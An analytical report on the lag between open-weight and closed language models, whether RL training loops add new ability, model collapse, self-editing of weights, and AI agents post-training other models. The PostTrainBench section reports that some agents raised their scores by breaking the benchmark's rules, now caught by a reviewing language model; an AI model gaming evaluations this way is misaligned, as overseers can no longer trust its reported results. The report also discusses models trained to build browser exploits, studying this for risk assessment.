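Seventeen benchmarks, eight private and nine public, have enough results to compare open and closed models over several years. For each one, the lag is the time between a closed model first passing a given score, such as 50%, and an open-weight model passing it. By this measure, the lag in 2026 was four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. Taken at face value, these figures imply that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

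The estimate of the lag from private benchmarks may be slightly too high. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark counted as private here, and closed developers could see some of the ARC-AGI puzzles when testers sent them to the developers' services. Both would raise the closed models' scores. Many benchmarks also test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a given score by luck. But the lag has followed much the same course on public and private benchmarks since 2023, and its size differs greatly between them.

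CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern within one evaluation, with the same testers running every model. The figures are percentages:

| Test | Tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | public | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
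| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser engine) | public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software engineering test, and by 36 points on PortBench, a private one. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, based on standard benchmarks, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

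Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, though, because ExploitBench is public and GLM-5.2 still does badly on it. The first two tests in the table are so easy for current models that they all score above 90%, which would hide a large difference in ability even if none had been trained on the questions. PortBench is both hard and private, and its results don't show how much of the 36 points comes from difficulty and how much from secrecy. Tests that are both hard and private are better for measuring how far behind a model is.

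Poor hosting could make an open-weight model look further behind than it is. People who run private benchmarks often avoid the developer's own service, because using it would reveal the questions to the developer, and instead use a copy hosted by another company. Errors in that company's setup can make the model slightly worse without anyone noticing. CAISI ruled this out fairly well for GLM-5.2. It downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and first reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks, and it still found a gap on PortBench.

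Long tasks seem to widen the gap too. AISI put the gap at seven months on its simulated networks and four months on narrow tasks, though it treats the networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. On one network, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked a particular hacking skill at that point or lost track of a long plan. Either failure would matter to someone who wanted an agent to run experiments for days.

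### Models that companies keep to themselves

Epoch can only score models that have enough public results. A company's best model may have none, because the company is still testing it for safety or does not want to help its competitors. The estimates above therefore measure how far open-weight models trail the closed models with public results, and the gap to the best closed models is probably larger.

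Nobody outside the companies knows by how much, but some past delays give an idea of the size. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also suppose that Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would mean a delay of 114 days before the release of Claude Fable 5. If $L$ is the lag between public releases and $d$ is the time a company has its model before the public does, someone who waits for open weights is

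$$L + d$$

behind the company's own staff. With CAISI's six months for GLM-5.2 and a delay of 114 days, that comes to nearly ten months.

This is only an illustration, since the delay differs from model to model. CAISI's table gives more direct evidence because it includes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not made generally available. Mythos Preview scored only 2 points higher than GPT-5.5, which anyone could pay to use, on PortBench, but more than 16 points higher on ExploitBench. So the lead of a model withheld from general release may vary widely between fields.

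Whether to count $d$ depends on the question. A hospital worried about hackers needs to know how long after an ability appears in public closed models it will appear in open-weight ones. For self-improvement, the relevant comparison is with the companies' internal models, because their researchers use those to build the next ones.

### Whether the lag is growing

Serious sources give very different estimates of the gap. Cloutier and colleagues think open-weight models are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three periods, choose different benchmarks for each, and conclude that the time open-weight developers need to match the first closed model of a period halves with each period. In the first, Llama 2 70B had a combined score of 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open-weight models did not close that gap until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The second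 period began in September 2024 with o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, and a new version of DeepSeek-R1 matched it after 8.5 months. In the third, the period of agents, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

Three data points make a weak trend, and the third depends on which closed model starts the period. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5, although GPT-5.2 did better on their own benchmarks. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, and a drop from 8.5 months to six is much less than halving. Closed developers also sped up, with OpenAI and Anthropic releasing a leading model every 120 days on average in the second period and every 51 days in the third. So by the time an open-weight model had caught up with the first closed model of the period, the leaders had moved ahead by about two more releases in the second period and about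 three in the third, though each release may now be a smaller step.

Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports an even more optimistic reading from Bloomberg Intelligence analysts, who put the gap between American and Chinese models at 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and most recently 3%. The latest figure is the difference between 83.4 for Anthropic's model and 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the LiveBench benchmark. It measures a difference in scores, not a lag in time. When models score near the top of a test, months of progress may add only a couple of points, so a shrinking percentage can mean that the test has become too easy.

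In a comparison of seventeen benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has since grown on both public and private tests. The starting point weakens this finding, because January 2025 was an unusually good month for open weights and almost any later date looks bad next to it. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also expects the gap to grow. The late November article warns that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as the United States tightens its controls on chips and distillation. Distillation has probably helped to keep the gap small.

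Raschka's figures from the same weeks show the opposite. His release-day lags were 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but then 175 for Amazon Ergo. He uses one fixed early version of a general index to compare models from different years. As models improve, that version may no longer separate the best ones well.

The trends most likely conflict because the lag goes up and down. It widens when a closed developer finds something new, as OpenAI did with reasoning in 2024 and the leaders did with cyber skills in April 2026, and it narrows as others learn to copy it. The drop in AISI's estimate of the lag, from six to ten months down to four to seven, fits the narrowing phase of such a cycle. Since 2023, open-weight models have neither closed the gap for long nor fallen far behind. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have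 consistently shown Chinese models behind over the past year, while people have kept saying that China is catching up. Both can be true if Chinese models are improving faster than before, but only as fast as the leading models.

### The measure that matters for AI research

AI research uses narrow skills such as writing training code, finding out why a run failed, and keeping a series of experiments going for days. A general index mixes these skills with many others, and open-weight models look best on tests with short questions and known answers.

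WeirdML is a private benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning problems. In each, the model has to work out the structure of some data and write a program that learns from it, with five tries to improve the result. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes WeirdML results up to the summer of 2025. It took more than a year for an open-weight model to equal GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, released four months after o1-preview, did not match it, and no open-weight model had done so after eleven months.

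At least for o1-preview, open-weight models took longer to catch up on tests that more closely resembled research. R1 equalled o1-preview on Raschka's general index after 130 days. On the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, matching it took 8.5 months and a second version of R1. On machine-learning problems, no open-weight model had matched it after eleven months.

Other evidence, though thin, supports this. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Its estimate for the version of Kimi K2 that Moonshot released in November 2025 was just under an hour, about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older. GLM-5.2 did far worse than its general scores would suggest on PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a whole program and get the details right. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 beat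 Claude Fable 5 on their combined score, but they still prefer Fable for their own daily work. Part of the reason is Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, but they also think that benchmarks are a poor proxy for real work.

Seven to ten months is a better guess than Epoch's four for how far open-weight models trail released closed models in research ability. They probably trail internal models by a few months more. These guesses could easily be wrong, because the WeirdML and METR results are from 2025 and nobody has published an equally detailed comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

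For some tasks the lag hardly matters. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Training a better model is a different task, and testing whether a lagging model can do it means having it try, as PostTrainBench does by giving an agent another model to train.

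## Whether training in a loop adds new ability

An agent that trains a downloaded model is limited by its training method. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether training on checked answers helps a model find solutions it could not have found before or only makes it more consistent. So far, this training seems to mostly improve consistency in competition mathematics and sometimes lead to new solutions in less familiar tasks. Better consistency alone can still make a very large difference on long tasks.

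### One round of training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has several versions. A common one, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, for example 16.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The training software turns each reward into an advantage, a number that compares the answer with the rest of its group.
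4. The software changes the weights slightly, so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the advantage of answer $i$ as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}.$$

$r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers pass. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If only one answer passes, its advantage is about 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

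If all 16 answers fail or all 16 pass, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model therefore learns only from problems that it solves only some of the time. Cai and colleagues point out that this leaves out the problems just beyond the model's ability, which it most needs to learn from.

### Counting attempts

A normal benchmark gives a model one attempt at each problem, which can make a small change look like a new ability. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem each time it tries. It will usually fail the benchmark, but its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is

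$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{64} \approx 0.73.$$

Researchers call this figure pass@64, or pass@k for k attempts, and average it over all the problems in a test. Training might raise the model's chance of answering correctly on the first try from 2% to 60%. That would be very useful, but someone with a program to check the answers could already have got a correct one by running the original model 64 times.

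If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a group of 16 answers contains a success only 1.6% of the time. On average, training would take about 63 groups before the model learned anything from one. If the chance were one in a million, it would take about 62,500. So this kind of training will almost never find some of the solutions that a model could produce in principle.

To find out whether training has added ability, researchers give the original model and the trained one the same large number of attempts at each problem. If the original catches up, training has mainly made existing solutions more frequent, an effect researchers call sharpening. If the trained model stays well ahead, it has probably learned to solve new problems. Lucky guesses can distort this test. Answers in AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses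 would include the right answer about 64% of the time.

### Competition mathematics: mostly sharpening

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on published models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning, most of them built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, for example, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. To check whether the original model was just guessing, they read its reasoning on the hardest questions it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. For 24 of 25 questions, at least one chain of reasoning was valid.

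Yue and colleagues won a best-paper runner-up award at the NeurIPS conference, and much of the later research responds to their result. In the same year, Liu and colleagues reported an opposing result, that long training did expand the set of problems a model could solve, most of all where the original model was weak. They used a method called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists its main ingredients as more training steps, a wide variety of tasks, and periodic resets of the reference model, a saved copy that limits how far the training can drift.

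Both results looked less certain after Chen Yang (2026) retested published models in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*. Testers limit the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in each answer. With a limit of about 8,000, Liu and colleagues' starting model ran out of tokens in 30.6% of its answers and the ProRL model in 2.0%. Unfinished answers count as wrong, so the original model looked weaker than it was. Across nine published models at the usual limits, no case of an original model overtaking its trained version remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

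Chen Yang then raised the limit to about 32,000 tokens and collected 1,060 competition problems. This time the ProRL model fell behind its original, at some point between 12 and 63 attempts. Another model with 1.5 billion parameters also fell behind, but two models with 7 billion did not. So the result of Yue and colleagues does not hold for every model. Prolonged training did not prevent the loss in competition mathematics, but it may still help with the unfamiliar tasks for which Liu and colleagues reported the largest gains, which this test did not include.

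Training made hard problems easier on average, but it made some harder. The original model solved two particular AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After ProRL training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other never. The loss comes from the 2% to 3% of solvable problems on which the trained models repeatedly settled on the same wrong answer. Giving the models the first part of a correct solution usually didn't help. This matters for a loop because the next round can't reinforce a correct solution that the model no longer produces.

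*What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) divides the change in first-try score for 20 published models into three parts. Finishing means answering more often before the tokens run out. Reliability means getting a larger share of the finished answers right. Reach means solving problems that the original model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus problems lost in the same way.

Where the token limit was tight, finishing made up 82% of the change. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, trained models solved one group of problems 68% of the time, and the original models solved them 44% of the time. Raising the limit to 64,000 brought the original models to 80%. Where the original models already had enough tokens, the main gain was in reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four physics and mathematics tests. Even that is probably an overestimate, because eight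 failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had seemed to solve, just five still fit that description after more attempts and a closer reading.

All 20 models had learned to reason at length before this training, most of them by distillation, so reinforcement learning may have had less to add. Smaller experiments are still consistent with the overall finding. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes 29 word problems that a small model got right only after training, although the original model solved every one of them within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why*, a model solved 20 of 30 test problems within 64 attempts before training and 19 afterwards, so its developers cancelled a longer training run. Thirty problems are too few to settle the general question, as the developers acknowledge, but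 the result was a reasonable basis for deciding how to use their own budget.

### Tasks where trained models solved more

Results outside competition mathematics give more support to the idea that training adds new ability. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model with 27 billion parameters to write formal specifications, precise statements of what a program must do. After fine-tuning on examples, the model solved 85.7% of the test problems within 256 attempts. After reinforcement learning it solved 96.3%, and it beat the earlier version's 256-attempt score with only eight attempts. It solved 33 problems that the earlier version could not, and failed only one that the earlier version had solved. The gap narrowed as the number of attempts grew, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve, but it was still more than ten points at 256 attempts.

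*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment, with five levels of artificial problems. The original model solved none of the problems at the three hardest levels in 64 attempts, and even 1,024 attempts helped little. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts. These problems required shortcuts. Because a shortcut can be an invalid step that happens to produce the right answer, the researchers also had to inspect the reasoning. Reinforcement learning eventually beat fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, a method closer to the simple self-training in STaR.

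*KARL* (2026) describes training GLM 4.5 Air, an open-weight model, as an agent that researches questions. After three rounds, the trained model's best result from two attempts was better than the original's best from sixteen. That is a large practical gain, but sixteen attempts are too few to show that the original could never have done as well. In the studies of mathematics, original models often needed many more than that to catch up.

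The order of training may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning after fine-tuning mostly made the model more reliable on questions it could already solve. But when applied directly to a model from partway through pretraining, it also raised the share of questions the model solved at least once in 32 attempts. The paper suggests that the fine-tuned model had less left to discover because fine-tuning had already shown it solutions to the same questions.

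*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that a model can build a complex new skill by getting better at simple steps it already knows, which could reconcile many of these results. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. If the steps are independent and the model can't correct mistakes, it will complete the whole task about once in 27,000 attempts. Training that raises the success rate of each step to 95% raises the rate for the whole task to about 36%. The model could already do every step, but for practical purposes it has gained a new ability. An agent that runs experiments for days depends on this kind of reliability, so training could still add to the risk even if it only sharpens skills the model already has.

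The model still has to get some rewards during training. At one success in 27,000 attempts, nearly every group of 16 answers to the full task would contain no correct answer, and the model would learn nothing from it. A sensible developer would first train the model on parts of the task and then on longer combinations. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the field, reaches the similar view that reinforcement learning sharpens a model on tasks it can already do and may produce new behaviour on tasks at the edge of its ability.

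Cai and colleagues tried to move that edge deliberately. They first gave each of five models 256 attempts at every training problem to find the ones it could barely solve or not solve at all. In each round, a teacher model wrote solutions to 20 of these problems, and they fine-tuned on those solutions before using ordinary reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the average score for 256 attempts on mathematics tests had risen by 9.8 points, whereas reinforcement learning without this help lowered it by 0.5. A small amount of outside help can therefore make a large difference, but it requires access to a model that can provide it.

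### Models that set their own tasks

A training loop meant to run for a long time needs new problems at the right level of difficulty. Self-play is meant to have the model provide them. Game programs became better than any human at Go partly by playing against themselves. This worked because the rules always determine the winner and the opponent improves along with the player. Language models need a similarly reliable way to judge their attempts at a problem.

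In Absolute Zero, a method Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, the same model writes small programming problems and solves them. It might write a program and then predict the output for some input, or find an input that produces a given output. Running the program gives the correct answer. The model also gets a reward for writing problems, which is highest for those it solves occasionally and zero for those it always or never solves. This keeps the problems near the level at which the model can learn from them using GRPO.

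Self-play for software engineering applies the idea to real code. A model inserts a bug into an existing program and then tries to repair it, and the program's tests check the repair. Z.ai used a related method, though not strictly self-play, to train GLM-5.3. According to SiliconANGLE, specialised AI agents generated practice environments modelled on real software projects, and some of the exercises took days to complete. Real projects are useful because they contain difficulties that a model would be unlikely to invent.

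R-Zero, another method from 2025, uses no outside checker. One copy of a model, the challenger, writes mathematics questions, and another copy, the solver, answers each of them many times. The solver's most common answer counts as correct. R-Zero's developers, Huang and colleagues, found that this answer was right for 79% of the questions in the first round but only 63% in the third, because the questions had become harder.

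Suppose the solver gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and makes one particular mistake 45% of the time. Majority voting will usually choose the mistake, and training on it will make it more common, so it will win the next round's vote by a wider margin. Using more attempts per vote makes this worse, because the mistake becomes more likely to win.

A model can learn in a loop without outside help as long as it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. It often is, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one. But training narrows this gap, and once the model usually produces the best answer it can recognise, training on its own judgements can improve it little further. Ren and colleagues divide the signals a model can learn from into its own demonstrations, its own evaluations and its experience in an environment. Experience is the most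 promising of these for a long loop, because the result of running a program or an experiment doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

Even a perfect checker does not guarantee steady progress. In *Reap* (2026), a model learned to prove theorems in a formal language that a program can check. It proved 62.3% of 244 test problems within 32 attempts before reinforcement learning, and 78.3% at a later stage. The next stage added only four problems, bringing the share to 79.9%. Its proofs did become shorter, from an average of 11.2 steps to 5.2 on the problems that every version could solve. The last stage therefore mostly improved proofs that the model could already find.

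Many important tasks have no reliable checker. *SARL* (2026) calls this a bottleneck, because current reinforcement learning relies heavily on tasks with objective answers. A correct final answer also doesn't mean the reasoning was good. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that a model can learn to answer correctly even though its written reasoning does not support the answer, or has little effect on it. If the next task depends on that reasoning, a good score can give a false impression of progress.

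AI research is only partly suited to a training loop. A loop works well for experiments with a single score, like those in Karpathy's Autoresearch, but not for choosing research directions, at least until models can learn that judgement from the results of many past projects.

### Model collapse and how to avoid it

Training a model on its own unchecked text is riskier. In a 2024 *Nature* article, Shumailov and colleagues described how models degrade when each generation learns from text that the previous generation wrote, which they called model collapse. Rare content disappears first, because the sampled text may not include it, and small errors build up until the output becomes useless. People sometimes cite the article as proof that AI can't improve by learning from AI.

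The outcome depends heavily on whether developers throw the old data away. As a simple illustration, imagine that a "model" learns only one number, the average height of a population, from 1,000 measurements. Let $v$ be the expected squared error from using a sample instead of the whole population. The first model then generates 1,000 new heights around its own estimate, the second model learns from those, and so on. If each model learns only from the latest heights, a new error joins the old ones every time, and after $g$ generations the expected squared error is

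$$g\,v.$$

If each model learns from all the heights so far, including the original measurements, the new sample makes up half of the data in the second generation, a third in the next, and so on. The expected squared error is then

$$v\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots + \frac{1}{g^2}\right) < 1.65\,v.$$

After ten generations, the error is $10v$ if new data replaces the old and about $1.55v$ if the data accumulates. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) proved that accumulating data similarly limits the error in linear regression, and found that it also prevented collapse in small language models.

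Someone who downloads an open-weight model can keep using human text and can go back to the original weights, so model collapse need not stop them. But keeping the human text only prevents the model from getting much worse. In the height example, no later model contains more information about the population than the first one did, because nobody new was measured. A checker adds information from outside. If a model writes 16 programs and the tests reject 15, the test results add information about which one works, even though the model wrote all 16. The most important thing about a loop's data is therefore whether something independent of the model has tested it.

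### A model that edits its own weights

Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tried a more direct form of self-improvement in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave the 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 access to its own weights, its marked answers to practice problems and a limited number of test runs. The model could write code to change its weights, but it couldn't use the gradients that ordinary training uses to calculate how to change each weight. After the model's best edit, 63.8% of its attempts at 490 unseen mathematics problems were correct, up from 57.2%.

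The improvement came largely from finishing more answers, which is the first of Shan Yang's three parts. The edit raised one setting by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type, and fewer answers ran out of tokens as a result. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering. The model found a small change that reduced this easily measured fault, which is useful, but there is little sign that it learned any new mathematics.

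Each session began with the original weights, not the result of the previous session, so the gains did not accumulate, although the title might also suggest a model that keeps improving by editing itself. Under the full checking procedure, the researchers' software tested the proposed edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions that used this procedure. Fan and colleagues leave the obvious next experiment, in which the improved model edits itself again, to future work.

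The results varied with the size of the model. The smallest version, with 2 billion parameters, made no edit. The versions with 4 and 9 billion changed their weights more or less at random and broke themselves. Only the largest version studied its failures, tested its ideas and rejected edits that made things worse. It also partly repaired a copy of itself that the researchers had damaged, raising the copy's accuracy from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. A better model might find better edits, but results from four sizes of one model are not enough to predict how much better those edits would be.

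### Whether the gains spread: GLM-5.3 and Composer

An open-weight model won't catch up in general ability if each round of training improves it only at the tasks in that round. Some evidence suggests that gains spread to other tasks. Shan Yang took models trained mainly on competition mathematics and also tested them on physics problems. In all sixteen cases where the original model had enough tokens to finish most of its answers, the trained model was more reliable at physics, by about three percentage points on average. Where developers had published the training mix, physics made up at most about 1% of it. But physics problems are fairly similar to mathematics problems, so this doesn't show that the training would improve skills such as planning a research project.

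GLM-5.3 provides evidence from a much larger model. Z.ai announced it in August 2026, about two months after GLM-5.2. In its model card for *GLM-5.3*, the company writes that both models use the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said the same about the base, which has 743 billion parameters, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. The scores in the model card show how large and uneven the gains were:

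| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (work in a command line) | 81.0 | 88.2 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| Toolathlon Verified (use of software tools) | 59.9 | 73.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 54.7 | 62.5 |
| CyberGym (finding security flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser engine) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work, as a rating) | 1508 | 1769 |

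Most of these are Z.ai's own measurements, although the testing company Artificial Analysis produced the GDPval-AA ratings. CAISI had independently scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 on ExploitBench, close to Z.ai's 24.4, so Z.ai does not seem to have understated the older model's ability. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, a big improvement in two months, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored above 76.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained its model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai's description of the new hacking ability as "emergent" could therefore be misleading. The model may have improved faster than the company expected, but its hacking ability did not come from coding practice alone.

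The gain in professional work is better evidence that the improvement spread beyond code. One possible explanation is that the tests in the table all reward a model for using tools well and keeping track of a task. Getting better at that would raise many scores at once and help the model run experiments, but it would not necessarily give the model more knowledge or better research ideas.

GLM-5.3 therefore shows that a developer can get much more out of an existing base model, but not how much of the gain came from a loop. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai extended GLM-5.2's training recipe to a larger and more varied set of environments but has not disclosed its training data. That data could include answers from stronger models. The scores also don't include a comparison with hundreds of attempts by GLM-5.2, which would help separate new ability from sharpening. The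 distinction hardly matters for the risk of hacking, since a reliable attack is dangerous whether or not the older model could occasionally have managed it. It matters more for predicting how long the gains can continue with the same base model.

Z.ai made the base model itself, whereas Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trained its Composer models from one of Moonshot's Kimi bases. A company can therefore build a specialised product without pretraining the base model itself. Cursor has an advantage over most people who download a model, because it can learn from how programmers use its editor. Composer is also a model for writing code, so its success is weak evidence that the same approach would bring an open-weight model to the frontier in everything else. For self-improvement, a coding model might be enough to speed up experiments, but Cursor's engineers still chose what to train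 and how to judge the result.

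## How well AI agents can train other models

To take over from Cursor's engineers, an agent would have to choose the training data, set up the runs and decide which result to keep. During 2026 agents became good at this when the target model was small and the goal was a higher test score, and open-weight agents did almost as well as closed ones. But almost all published results are for target models with four billion parameters or fewer, and the agents mostly combine methods that people had already developed.

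### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a small base model, a target test, one Nvidia H100 chip, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score. The agent gets no starter code, training data or advice. The four base models, which have 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, are two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, Google's Gemma-3-4B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B. The seven tests cover competition mathematics (AIME 2025), school word problems (GSM8K), graduate science questions (GPQA), short Python functions (HumanEval), creative writing, medical conversations, and function calling, which means writing a correct instruction to a software tool. This makes 28 combinations of model and test for each agent.

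In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. The base model got none of 20 sample problems right. The agent found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove examples that resembled the test, and began training on about 203,000 of the rest. Almost six hours later, the command timed out with 38% of the training done. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and completed a run. It then tracked down a missing configuration file that was blocking the evaluation, and did one more run. The final model solved 37.3% of the problems, and the agent's own model calls cost $4.62.

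The overall score is a weighted average. Let $v_i$ be the average score on test $i$ of the versions that the vendors post-trained themselves, and $b_i$ the average score of the base models. The weight of the test is

$$w_i = \frac{1/(v_i - b_i)}{\sum_j 1/(v_j - b_j)}.$$

The base models score 7.5 overall, and the vendors' versions score 51.1. The vendors' versions beat the base models by 27.5 points on AIME and by 83.5 on function calling, so a point on AIME adds about three times as much to the overall score as a point on function calling. Closing the whole gap on any one test adds about 6.2 points overall.

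In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2, which is 36% of the way from the base models' score to that of the vendors' versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9. The best open-weight agent was GLM-5 at 13.9, followed by Kimi K2.5 at 10.3. Some older open-weight models did not improve on the base models.

Agents sometimes beat the vendors on a single test. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, while Google's own version scores 67%. But Google had to make a model that could do many things, while the agent could sacrifice all other abilities. Epoch AI describes the overall score as a measure of broad post-training competence. That fits the agent, but the agent produces 28 specialized models rather than one good general model.

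Even the score of 23.2 overstates how well the March agents train models. The base models do badly partly because they have never seen the chat format the tests use. Qwen3-1.7B gets 8.5% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing. When Rank and colleagues dropped that format and put a few worked examples in the prompt, the base models scored 18.1 with no training. About 5.7 of the 23.2 points that Opus 4.6 earned came from function calling. On the other six tests together, its trained models did slightly worse than the untrained models given examples.

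Later agents are clearly past that stage. The official results for version 1.1 of the benchmark, from July 2026, include these, as *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists them:

| Agent model | Weights | Harness | Overall score | Function calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | Codex | 36.2 | 94.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | Claude Code | 32.9 | 47.1 |
| Kimi K3 | open | Claude Code | 32.0 | 9.7 |
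| GLM-5.2 | open | Claude Code | 31.7 | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | closed | Claude Code | 28.6 | 76.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | Codex | 27.2 | 56.1 |
| Vendors' own versions | – | – | 51.1 | 85.0 |

Some agents had raised their scores by breaking the rules, so a language model now reviews each run, and any run it flags gets only the base model's score. Version 1.1 tightened these defences. Version 1.2 followed in September with separate rules for judging how agents use online services, so scores from versions 1.1 and 1.2 don't belong in one ranking. The change from the March version to 1.1 seems to have mattered less. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.6 in March and 22.0 under version 1.1, and GPT-5.4 went from 20.2 to 19.0. Better agents therefore probably account for most of the rise from 23 to 36.

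Open-weight models had nearly caught up by this measure. GPT-5.6 Sol leads Kimi K3 by 4.3 points overall, but function calling alone adds 6.3 points to its lead, so Kimi K3 did better on the other six tests combined. Function calling scores also vary the most of the seven. In March, GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5 on function calling with a standard deviation of 41 points, as one would expect if a run either gets the output format right or scores almost nothing.

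GLM-5.2 is ahead of GPT-5.5 here, although it trailed by 36 points on PortBench. One reason may be that fine-tuning a small model takes a much shorter program and can draw on many known recipes. The comparison leaves out the newest closed models, such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, so it shows that open-weight agents are level with recent closed ones, but not necessarily with the best.

### What the harness contributes

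A model's score can depend heavily on its harness, the software that runs it as an agent. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20 in OpenAI's own Codex harness but 7.7, hardly better than no training, in the open-source harness OpenCode. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17 in both.

Those are general harnesses for programming. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for training models. It makes the agent check how the test formats its questions before preparing data, try a small run before a large one, use one fixed training program, read 15 random answers after each evaluation, and record the result and the next step. With these rules, GPT-5.4's score rose from 23.2 to 26.9, and the score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model, rose from 12.1 to 19.6. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained about twice as many points but still scored lower than GPT-5.4 had without the rules.

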